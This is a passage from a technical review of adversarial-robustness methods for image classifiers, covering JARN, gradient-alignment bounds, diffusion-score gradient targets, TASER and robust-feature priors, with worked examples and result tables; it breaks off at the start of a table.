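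However, JARN's gradients did slow the attacks, which is a milder form of masking. Five steps of PGD left half of the images correctly classified, although almost all of them have an adversarial example within the limit. FAB, which uses the gradients of the class scores to look for the smallest harmful change, also failed on most images. Chan and colleagues describe such an effect in one-step adversarial training, where the first steps of an attack stay trapped close to the original image and only an attack with more steps escapes.

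The JARN paper tested for gradient masking with transferred adversarial examples. After 20 PGD steps, accuracy was 76.7% on examples made for an adversarially trained network, 17.4% on those made for a second JARN network with different starting weights, and 15.5% on those made for the network itself. Because the direct attack lowered accuracy the most, the paper concluded that JARN's robustness does not rely on gradient masking. But this comparison only ranks the attacks, and all of them may be far from the best possible one. It is also odd that the network's own gradients gave the attacker an advantage of only 1.9 points over those of the second JARN network. For the version combined with one-step adversarial training, the advantage was 12.6 points.

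### What nobody has re-tested

RobustBench still listed JARN in April 2026, in 97th place out of 99. Its robust accuracy of 0.26% and clean accuracy of 93.79% exactly match the 2020 evaluation, so the entry probably reports the same measurement.

*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) also repeats the 0.26%, but attributes it to the version with one-step adversarial training. The paper's row for that version puts its clean accuracy of 84.8% next to the PGD results of JARN alone. There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for the combined method, though a reader could easily conclude from this row that it collapsed too. The combined method scored 46.7% under 20 PGD steps, while one-step adversarial training alone scored 0.01%. If the 46.7% held up, the discriminator would have prevented the collapse that often affects one-step training. This would not make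 JARN an alternative to adversarial examples, since the combined method trains on them.

Croce and Hein did not evaluate the MNIST and SVHN networks either. The MNIST result of 98.1% is hard to believe, because the most robust MNIST network they tested reached 93.96% under AutoAttack at the same limit. They also showed that PGD can overstate robustness on MNIST, where one network scored 98.79% under 100 steps of PGD but 90.86% under Square Attack.

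### The alignment bound

Chan and colleagues support JARN with a theorem by Etmann and colleagues that relates a network's robustness to the alignment between its gradient and the image. For a network with ReLU activations, the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of its closest rival is a linear function near any given image $x$:

$$f_i(x)-f_j(x)=g\cdot x+\beta ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the difference and $\beta$ is a constant that comes from the network's bias terms. Etmann and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest decision boundary then becomes

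$$\tilde\rho(x)=\frac{|g\cdot x+\beta|}{\|g\|_2}.$$

They call this the linearised robustness. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\tilde\rho(x)\;\le\;\frac{|g\cdot x|}{\|g\|_2}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The first term on the right is the alignment. It equals the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient, so it is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image. When $\beta$ is zero, alignment and linearised robustness are equal.

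In all other cases the theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so high alignment permits robustness but does not guarantee it. Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.6, 0.8), and therefore length 1, and the classifier's gradient is also (0.6, 0.8). The alignment is 1, the highest possible value for this image. If $\beta=-0.99$, the score difference is only 0.01, and a change of length 0.01 reaches the boundary, even though the theorem's bound is 1.99.

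Low alignment does not rule out robustness either. If the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the image, and $\beta=0.5$, the alignment is zero but the distance to the boundary is 0.5. Chan and colleagues write $|\beta|$ as a fixed constant, but in a real network it varies from image to image and can change during training.

Etmann and colleagues warn that the right-hand side may be much larger than the robustness. The link they found between robustness and alignment holds for medians over many images, and on MNIST the alignment eventually stopped rising as networks became more robust. Within a single ImageNet network, they found no visible correlation between how well an image's gradient aligned with it and how hard the image was to attack.

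### From the bound to the discriminator

Even if alignment did guarantee robustness, JARN's loss would not guarantee alignment. Chan and colleagues prove that $L_{\text{adv}}$ reaches its minimum when the adapted gradient of every image is the image itself, but their proof only requires the adapted gradients to have the same distribution as the images. Suppose the adapted gradient for each picture of a frog looked exactly like some picture of a truck, and vice versa. The discriminator receives one picture at a time, so it could not detect the swap, and the loss would still be at its minimum. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) avoids this problem by giving the gradient an explicit target for every image and class.

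The adaptor weakens the connection further. If the classifier's gradients become 100 times larger and the adaptor's weights on them 100 times smaller, the discriminator receives the same input. The contest therefore places no direct limit on the size of the gradient, and neither does the edge loss. The gradients probably did shrink in practice, since Chan and colleagues found that the loss along the direction of an attack was about ten times lower for JARN than for an ordinary network.

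Etmann and colleagues had suggested a more direct way to increase alignment, a penalty on a class score $f_i$ of

$$\lambda\Big(\|x\|_2^2\,\|\nabla f_i(x)\|_2^2-\big(x\cdot\nabla f_i(x)\big)^2\Big).$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient is a multiple of the image and positive otherwise. A network can also lower it by shrinking the gradient without changing its direction. Any gain in robustness might then come from the smaller gradient, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of shrinking the gradient from that of aligning it with the image.

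Later measurements also count against treating alignment as a stand-in for robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares input gradients with the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the data distribution. For three kinds of robust training, the similarity between the two rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell.

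## Gradients taken from a diffusion model

For every training image and every class, Ganz and colleagues computed a direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. They then trained the classifier so that its gradients point in those directions, whereas JARN relies on a discriminator. Their best directions come from a diffusion model, so this is the most direct test so far of whether knowledge learned from images can replace adversarial examples.

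If someone repeatedly changes a picture to raise an ordinary network's score for "dog", the picture only becomes grainy, but with an adversarially trained network it begins to look like a dog. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect under randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Their main ImageNet network was trained on images with random noise rather than on attacks. Such perceptually aligned gradients are therefore not just a by-product of adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse relationship, asking whether aligned gradients can cause robustness.

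### The cosine loss and three simple targets

The training loss resembles the edge loss, but it has a separate target $g(x,c)$ for each class $c$:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1-\frac{\nabla_xf_c(x)\cdot g(x,c)}{\|\nabla_xf_c(x)\|_2\,\|g(x,c)\|_2}\right).$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The cosine again constrains only the gradient's direction. Ganz and colleagues chose it to separate the effect of alignment from the known effect of small gradients, but they do not report whether the gradients also shrank.

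Three of their four targets point from the image towards a representative $r_c$ of the class, so $g(x,c)=r_c-x$:

- For the one-image target, $r_c$ is an arbitrary training image of the class, the same one for every $x$.
- For the class-mean target, it is the average of all training images of the class.
- For the nearest-neighbour target, it is the image closest to $x$, by pixel distance, among a limited sample from the class.

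All three are data-derived, but none requires a learned model.

Their shared weakness is that the targets for all classes contain the same term, $-x$. For a two-pixel image (1, 1) and class representatives (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), the targets are (−0.8, −1) and (−1, −0.8), and the single direction (−1, −1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with both. As with the edge loss, a network could remove most of the loss by adding the same large function to every class score, which would not change its predictions.

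### Deriving a target from the score

The fourth target comes from a diffusion model. To train one, a program adds Gaussian noise of known strength $\sigma$ to an image, and a network learns to estimate the original from the noisy version $x_t$. If $D(x_t)$ is the best estimate, the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images, is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)=\frac{D(x_t)-x_t}{\sigma^2}.$$

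Suppose a noisy pixel has the value 0.70, the network estimates that its original value was 0.65, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The score at that pixel is −0.05/0.01 = −5, so darkening the pixel would make the noisy image more probable. If the network also receives a class label $c$, it estimates the class-conditional score, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t|c)$.

By Bayes' rule, $p(c|x_t)=p(x_t|c)\,p(c)/p(x_t)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the derivative of $\log p(c)$ is zero because a class's overall frequency does not depend on the pixels. This leaves

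$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c|x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t|c)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t).$$

The gradient of an ideal classifier's log probability for class $c$ equals the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. The diffusion model estimates both scores, and the difference between its estimates is the target.

In a simple example, each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes, which have Gaussian distributions of variance 1 centred at 1 and −1. At −1, the centre of the second class, the score for the first class is 2 and the unconditional score is 0.24, so the ideal gradient for the first class is 1.76. At 1, the two scores are 0 and −0.24, so the ideal gradient is only 0.24. The ideal gradient for a class is therefore small where the classifier is already confident in that class. The formula gives both the size and direction of the gradient, but the cosine loss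 discards the size.

The subtraction also removes the weakness of the simpler targets. The ideal class probabilities sum to one, so the targets, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero. The targets therefore cannot all point the same way, so one function shared by all the class scores cannot satisfy them.

The derivation applies to noisy images, while the classifier receives clean ones. Ganz and colleagues assume that at suitable noise levels, a noisy image has nearly the same class probabilities as the clean one. With very little noise, the label hardly helps the diffusion model clean up the image, so the scores with and without the label almost coincide and their difference is not very informative. With a lot of noise, little of the picture remains, and the target no longer depends on it. At the intermediate level they chose, the targets mostly changed the object itself and showed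 recognisable features of the new class.

A single diffusion network with an extra "no class" label supplied both scores, so the researchers did not have to match the scales of two separately trained models. They computed the targets in advance and trained the classifier only on the training images, with the usual crops and mirroring. The method therefore meets both definitions of "without adversarial examples", training only on natural images and training without attacks.

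### Results on CIFAR-10

Ganz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and a small vision transformer for 100 epochs each. The table shows accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | Transformer, clean | Transformer, $\ell_2$ | Transformer, $\ell_\infty$ |
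|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| One image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
| Score | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
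| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

On ResNet-18, the score target gives much more robustness than JARN's 0.26%. Ganz and colleagues call it comparable to adversarial training, which is fair for the $\ell_2$ attack, where it comes within 1.2 points of $\ell_\infty$ and 5.4 points of $\ell_2$ adversarial training. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, it is almost 14 points behind the network trained for that attack. It also lowers clean accuracy by 15 points, more than either form of adversarial training does.

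They suggest that the method does better against $\ell_2$ attacks because the cosine is a Euclidean measure. The $\ell_\infty$ limit is also a harder test, since it allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit.

The simple targets achieve most of the $\ell_2$ robustness on ResNet-18. One arbitrary image of each class works about as well as the mean of thousands of images, so precise knowledge of the class cannot explain most of this gain. As with the edge loss, the smoothness of the target may help by itself, but Ganz and colleagues do not report a test with a smooth target unrelated to the class. On the transformer, however, only the score target gives substantial robustness.

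The comparison between targets is not quite even, because each had its own best value of $\lambda$. On ResNet-18, the best value was 1.5 for the score and 0.2 for the other targets. On the transformer, it was 3 for the score and 0.1 for the others. Ganz and colleagues conclude that better targets allow a stronger penalty. Their experiments with the score target also show that raising $\lambda$ increases robustness, so some of the score's advantage may come from the stronger penalty.

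They did not compare their method with a plain gradient penalty. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, that penalty, which encodes no information about images, reached 39.60% under the same $\ell_\infty$ attack. The network and training recipe were different, so the gap of almost 16 points is not a controlled comparison. Still, it shows that this data-derived prior has yet to outperform the simplest hand-designed one against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

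### Other datasets and larger perturbations

The score target did best on STL, a dataset of ten classes with only 5,000 training images, each 96 pixels square. The $\ell_\infty$ limit on STL was 4/255. The $\ell_2$ limit was 0.5, the same as on CIFAR-10, which makes the attack weaker per pixel because an STL image has nine times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-100 used the same limits as CIFAR-10.

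| Training (ResNet-18) | STL, clean | STL, $\ell_2$ | STL, $\ell_\infty$ | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Class mean | 70.66 | 58.90 | 33.71 | 58.89 | 19.94 | 2.78 |
| Score | 74.79 | 65.96 | 43.53 | 55.94 | 29.25 | 8.24 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 54.90 | 46.33 | 28.30 | 52.92 | 26.31 | 14.63 |
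| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 54.99 | 46.04 | 23.33 | 58.05 | 30.51 | 8.03 |

Adversarial training is known to need many images, and on STL even the class mean beat it. Ten target gradients per image give the classifier far more information than a label does. That would help most when images are scarce or when the network overfits easily, as transformers do on CIFAR-10. It would also explain why the score target raised the transformer's clean accuracy by five points over ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, as on CIFAR-10, the score target was close to $\ell_2$ adversarial training and well behind $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

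Ganz and colleagues also tested attacks larger than those used in adversarial training. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 on CIFAR-10, the score-trained ResNet-18 kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 25.26% for the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 18.81% for the one trained on $\ell_2$ attacks. They acknowledge that training against the larger attack would make the $\ell_2$ network more robust to it but would greatly reduce its clean accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255, the score-trained network kept only 1.92%, compared with 8.02% for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. The score-trained network beat $\ell_2$ adversarial training on five of seven other attacks, including blurring and loss of contrast.

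The evidence on harder datasets is limited. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The score target reached 25.21% there under the $\ell_2$ attack and 5.50% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with 19.21% and 3.14% for the class mean and 2.37% and 0.00% for the ordinary network. The gain under the $\ell_\infty$ attack is small, and Ganz and colleagues give no adversarially trained baseline for this dataset.

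### The diffusion model's data and the baselines

Extra data probably does not explain these results. Ganz and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL. The examples with the "no class" label also came from the labelled classes, so the STL model did not use that dataset's large collection of unlabelled pictures. The appendix does not describe the TinyImageNet model.

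The baselines are a greater concern. The adversarially trained networks used the same learning rate and number of epochs as the score-trained ones, while only the new method had a coefficient tuned for each dataset. The $\ell_\infty$ baseline of 37.59% is below the 44.04% reached by Madry and colleagues' 2018 network, although a ResNet-18 is fairly small. The transformer baseline is weaker still, at 24.62%. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer on real images only, and it reached 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The claim that the score target beats adversarial training on transformers therefore applies to one small network and one recipe. On STL, adversarial training lost almost 28 points of clean accuracy, so a better recipe might have narrowed the gap there too.

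Ganz and colleagues also added the cosine loss to adversarial training:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ (ResNet-18) | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| The same with the cosine loss | 85.54 | 61.73 | 23.52 |
| TRADES, $\ell_\infty$ (Wide ResNet-34-10) | 83.04 | 57.41 | 43.54 |
| The same with the cosine loss | 84.59 | 62.66 | 45.78 |

The improvements are larger than the 0.37 points gained by adding a gradient penalty to adversarial training on ImageNet, which suggests that the targets contain information that the attacks don't provide. However, the TRADES baseline is again no better than the 2018 network. Using a diffusion model to generate training images can help adversarial training far more, and added 17 points under PGD in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

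Training with the cosine loss is about twice as fast as adversarial training with seven PGD steps, measured with one image at a time. This excludes the time to train the diffusion model, which takes several hours on CIFAR-10, but the model can then be reused for many classifiers.

### A line in a plane

A small example shows why the location of the data should matter for robustness. Suppose every training point lies on the horizontal axis of a plane, at $(a,0)$, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Because $x_2$ is always zero on the training data, $w_2$ has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it at its random starting value.

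With weights (0.2, 1), the point (5, 0) has a score of 1. An attacker can reach the decision boundary by moving the point 5 units along the line or only 1 unit perpendicular to the line. Setting $w_2=0$ puts the nearest boundary 5 units away but doesn't change the classifier's answers on the line, so the labels are no reason to prefer this second classifier.

When the training points lie on a line, a gradient target discourages the model's gradient from pointing across it. The nearest training point of another class is on the same line, so the nearest-neighbour target runs along the line, and any gradient across it lowers the cosine similarity with the target. The score target also runs along the line. Gaussian noise spreads every class across the line in the same way, so the component of the score in that direction is $-x_2/\sigma^2$ with or without a class label, and subtracting one score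 from the other removes it.

Ganz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the nearest-neighbour target. They placed 6,000 points on the line $x_2=2x_1$, in six clusters that alternate between two classes, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The network classified every test point correctly whether or not it was trained with the target. Under a ten-step PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 15, accuracy was 75.5% with the target and 0.0% without it. Neighbouring clusters are about 45 units apart, so the attack could not move a point into the other class's region of the line. In the network trained without the target, the decision boundary ran close alongside the line.

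A small penalty on $w_2^2$ also solves the problem, without a prior learned from data. It shrinks $w_2$ to zero because nothing in the classification loss opposes it, and a designer can choose it without knowing where the line is.

### The theorem of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi

In the plane only one direction is unconstrained, but for images there may be thousands. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, out of 3,072. They prove that ordinary training leaves large gradients in unused directions, for a network of the form

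$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(0,w_i\cdot x).$$

The inputs have $d$ dimensions, and all the training data lie in a flat subspace $P$ with $\ell$ fewer dimensions. The starting weights $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm1/\sqrt m$ and stay fixed. Suppose that $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at a point $x_0$ in $P$. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient perpendicular to $P$ has a length of at least

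$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

The proof uses the same mechanism as the line. Each training step changes $w_i$ by a combination of training inputs, which all lie in $P$, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ keeps its random initial value. Each of these parts has a squared length of about $\ell/d$. In high dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths approximately add up when the network combines them. If half of the units were active and CIFAR-10 images lay entirely within those 216 dimensions, the bound would be about 0.48, however long training lasted.

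A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the network is not linear. A second theorem therefore constructs one. With high probability, a perturbation perpendicular to $P$ changes the sign of the output, and its length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units whose output weight opposes the prediction. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the smaller this bound is. One direction works for many inputs, since it depends only on the leftover weights and on which answer the attacker wants to change. If every input coordinate is of order one, the input's length grows as $\sqrt d$, while the network's output on the training points nearest its boundary grows much more slowly. In high dimensions, the perturbation is then small compared with the input.

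These theorems explain a mechanism rather than the failure of real image classifiers. Photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and even the last 5% of the variance can influence training. The second theorem also requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. With 3,072 inputs and 216 data dimensions, only networks with at most eight hidden units meet it.

Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights, or a sufficiently strong squared-weight penalty, make the network more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data. As in the plane, a hand-designed preference can remove the leftover sensitivity without an estimate of the data's subspace.

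### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju extend the argument to curved manifolds in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. At each image, they split the gradient $g$ of a class output into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. Small Gaussian noise $u$ changes the output by about $g\cdot u$. They compare the average squared change when only the perpendicular part of the noise is present with the change under all of the noise:

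$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u_{\text{off}})^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)^2\big]}=\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

The left side measures sensitivity to leaving the manifold, relative to overall sensitivity, and the right side measures how far the gradient points off the manifold. If the manifold is a horizontal line and the gradient is (3, 1), both sides equal 0.1. When the noise is small, robustness off the manifold and alignment of the gradient with the manifold are the same property. Since the result concerns a ratio, a network with perfect alignment can still have a very large gradient along the manifold.

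A second theorem shows that if only some of a picture's pixels carry information about the class, such as those of a bird but not of the background, the ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the rest. This supports deriving the target from the ideal classifier, although pixels do not divide this cleanly in every dataset.

Standard robust training does not use any estimate of the manifold, so it may seem surprising that it produces aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju's explanation starts from the fact that the squared gradient penalty is the sum of two parts:

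$$\lambda\|g\|_2^2=\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2 .$$

Reducing the first part conflicts with classification, because the network has to respond to differences between real images. The second part can shrink without this conflict, so it should shrink first. If this is right, a uniform penalty incorporates some information about the manifold from the training images, without a separate model of them.

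Their experiments match this prediction. They estimated the manifold's directions on CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder and trained ResNet-18 networks with a gradient penalty, random noise or a smoothness penalty, at many strengths. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, in a stage they call excessive robustness, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. This stage explains why gradients eventually become less similar to the score as robustness rises, since a network that ignores differences between real images has no informative gradient.

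This suggests a possible advantage for a learned prior, which could suppress only the off-manifold part. The CIFAR-10 results of Ganz and colleagues do not show this advantage on ResNet-18, where the score target reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. One possible cause is the intermediate noise level, because the target describes an ideal classifier of noisy images, which cannot use fine detail, and the trained network may have the same limitation.

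### TASER

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, use the score in a penalty on the gradient's size instead of a target for its direction. For a single output $f$ of the network and the score $s(x)$ of the training data, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta f(x)+s(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each pixel. For the exact score, and under mild conditions, the expression inside the square averages to zero over the data, a fact known as a Stein identity. The penalty therefore measures how much the expression varies from image to image. In the robustness experiments, $f$ is a smooth version of the margin between the true class and its competitors.

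The score points in the direction of the fastest increase in density. Near a thin manifold, this is usually back towards the manifold, so the second term mostly measures sensitivity to leaving it. However, the score supplies only one direction at each image, whereas the cosine loss constrains the whole gradient.

For a linear function with gradient $g$ and Gaussian data with covariance $\Sigma$, TASER's penalty equals $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g$. If two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the penalty is 1.05 for the gradient (1, 1) and 20 for the gradient (1, −1). The structured penalty of Roth and colleagues gave 3.8 and 0.2 with the same matrix. When the matrix is the covariance of natural images, their penalty mainly suppresses gradients along directions in which the images vary a lot, whereas TASER suppresses gradients along directions in which they hardly vary.

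Kozyra and Reinert tested TASER on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, at first without cropping or mirroring the training images. The score came from a public diffusion model pretrained on CIFAR-10. TASER, when added to ordinary training with no adversarial examples, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 10.60% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.88% to 70.92%. They also added it to five versions of adversarial training. Average accuracy under AutoAttack and SPSA, an attack that uses only the model's outputs, rose by 6.32 points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.49 points.

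These baselines were weak because adversarial training overfits badly without augmentation. In a separate experiment, Kozyra and Reinert trained networks with TRADES and varied only the augmentation:

| Augmentation | Clean, TRADES | Clean, with TASER | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, with TASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 65.9 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Mirroring | 72.3 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 |
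| Mirroring and padded crops | 74.1 | 61.9 | 34.4 | 25.7 |

With full augmentation, which is standard practice, TASER lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. Plain TRADES with full augmentation was more robust than any network trained with TASER in either experiment. TASER's gain of 1.3 points with mirroring means little, because the unaugmented TRADES baseline differed by about three points between the two experiments.

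Kozyra and Reinert suspect a mismatch between the score model and the augmented images, but they have not isolated the cause. Padded crops contain borders that real photographs lack. However, a mirrored photograph is usually as plausible as the original, and mirroring alone removed most of the gain, so the mismatch may be only part of the reason. Augmentation and TASER may also prevent some of the same overfitting. The cosine loss of Ganz and colleagues worked with both crops and mirroring. They had computed its targets in advance for the original images, so they could transform each target together with its image.

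In one control, Kozyra and Reinert tested whether the content of the learned prior matters. They trained digit classifiers on MNIST and measured accuracy on MNIST-C, which adds blur, noise and other ordinary corruptions to the digits. Accuracy was 78.84% with standard training and 86.43% with TASER. When they rotated every score by 90 degrees towards a random direction, keeping its length, accuracy was 82.55%. About half of the gain remained even though the penalty no longer used the direction learned from the data. The rotated result comes from a single training run, and they did not repeat this control under adversarial attack.

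## Priors copied from a robust network or from the brain

A diffusion model learns what pictures look like, but not which patterns a classifier should ignore. Researchers have also tried to take priors from adversarially trained networks and animal visual systems, which already classify robustly.

### The robustified dataset

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, they call a function $f$ of the image a useful feature if its value correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

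$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust. If only robust features predicted the label, ordinary training should produce a robust classifier. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set from CIFAR-10:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be the activations in the layer before its output.
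2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they picked another training image at random, regardless of its class.
3. They changed the pixels of this second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations close to $g(x)$.
4. They added the resulting image to the new dataset with the label $y$.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, (1, 0.1) for every cat and (−1, −0.1) for every dog, and an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. Both numbers predict the class, but the attacker can reverse the sign of only the second. A robust network with $g(x)=x_1$ ignores the second number. When gradient descent makes a new cat, it sets the first number to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the result is (1, −0.1) when starting from a dog and (1, 0.1) when starting from a cat. The second number no longer predicts the label in the new dataset, so ordinary training doesn't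 teach a network to use it.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images under $\ell_2$ attacks. In a second version of each dataset, gradient descent started from random noise instead of a photograph and ran for 10,000 steps.

| Training | Clean | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, on robustified images (from photographs) | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
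| Ordinary, on robustified images (from noise) | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Ordinary, on images made with an ordinary network (from photographs) | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The last row is a control in which the features came from an ordinary network. The same procedure then gave almost no robustness, so the gain must come from the adversarially trained network. AutoAttack did not exist yet, but Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a different attack loss. Accuracy at the smaller perturbation limit levelled off at 48.27%.

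At the larger limit, the new classifier still has less than half the robust accuracy of the network it came from. Ilyas and colleagues found that it was less robust on new images than on its training images, and that the robustified images differ from real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) gives another explanation, that classifiers trained on robustified images go back to relying on non-robust features. The paper attributes this to how the dataset is built, and cites evidence that adversarially trained networks form their robust features by combining many non-robust ones.

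In the two-number example, this could happen if the robust network is still slightly sensitive to the second number, with $g(x)=x_1+0.1x_2$. Gradient descent then changes both numbers and turns the dog (−1, −0.1) into exactly (1, 0.1), so the second number predicts the label as well as it did before.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed each picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a chosen label. They then trained a new network on the changed pictures with the chosen labels. Most of these labels look wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the classes. This is a problem for any prior learned only from what predicts the label, because it would keep these non-robust features. In adversarial training, the designer's choice of norm and limit excludes them.

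### Robustness as a prior on features

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior. If the designer chooses perturbations that people do not react to, the network must learn to ignore them too, which encourages it to use features closer to those people use. They compare this to convolutional layers, which designers introduced to make networks insensitive to shifts.

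They tested the idea by changing one picture until its features matched those of a second picture. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first picture, even though its features nearly matched the second's. With an adversarially trained network, the result looked like the second picture. This worked even for pictures from classes absent from the training data. Matching the features closely took changes much larger than the limit used in training. A prior about tiny perturbations had therefore changed how the network represents pictures in general.

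A prior copied from a robust network is partly learned and partly hand-designed. The network learns its features from the training photographs, but a person chooses the norm and the limit that determine which features it discards.

### Matching a robust teacher's gradients

Three of the four researchers behind JARN also tried copying a robust network's input gradients. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, call their method input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). The teacher is a network that has had adversarial training on a different dataset. They replace its last layer, train the new layer briefly on natural images from the target dataset, and then freeze the whole network. The student trains on natural images with the loss

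$$L+\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\|J_s-J_t\|_2^2 ,$$

where $J_s$ and $J_t$ are the input gradients of student and teacher. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is a discriminator loss like JARN's, but the discriminator compares the student's gradients with the teacher's instead of with photographs. The last term compares the two gradients for the same image. It would therefore detect a swap between frogs and trucks, which JARN's discriminator could not, and it constrains the gradient's size as well as its direction.

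The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet images are twice as wide and high as CIFAR-10 images, so the student's images had to be enlarged for the Tiny-ImageNet teacher, either by a fixed formula or by a small learned filter.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
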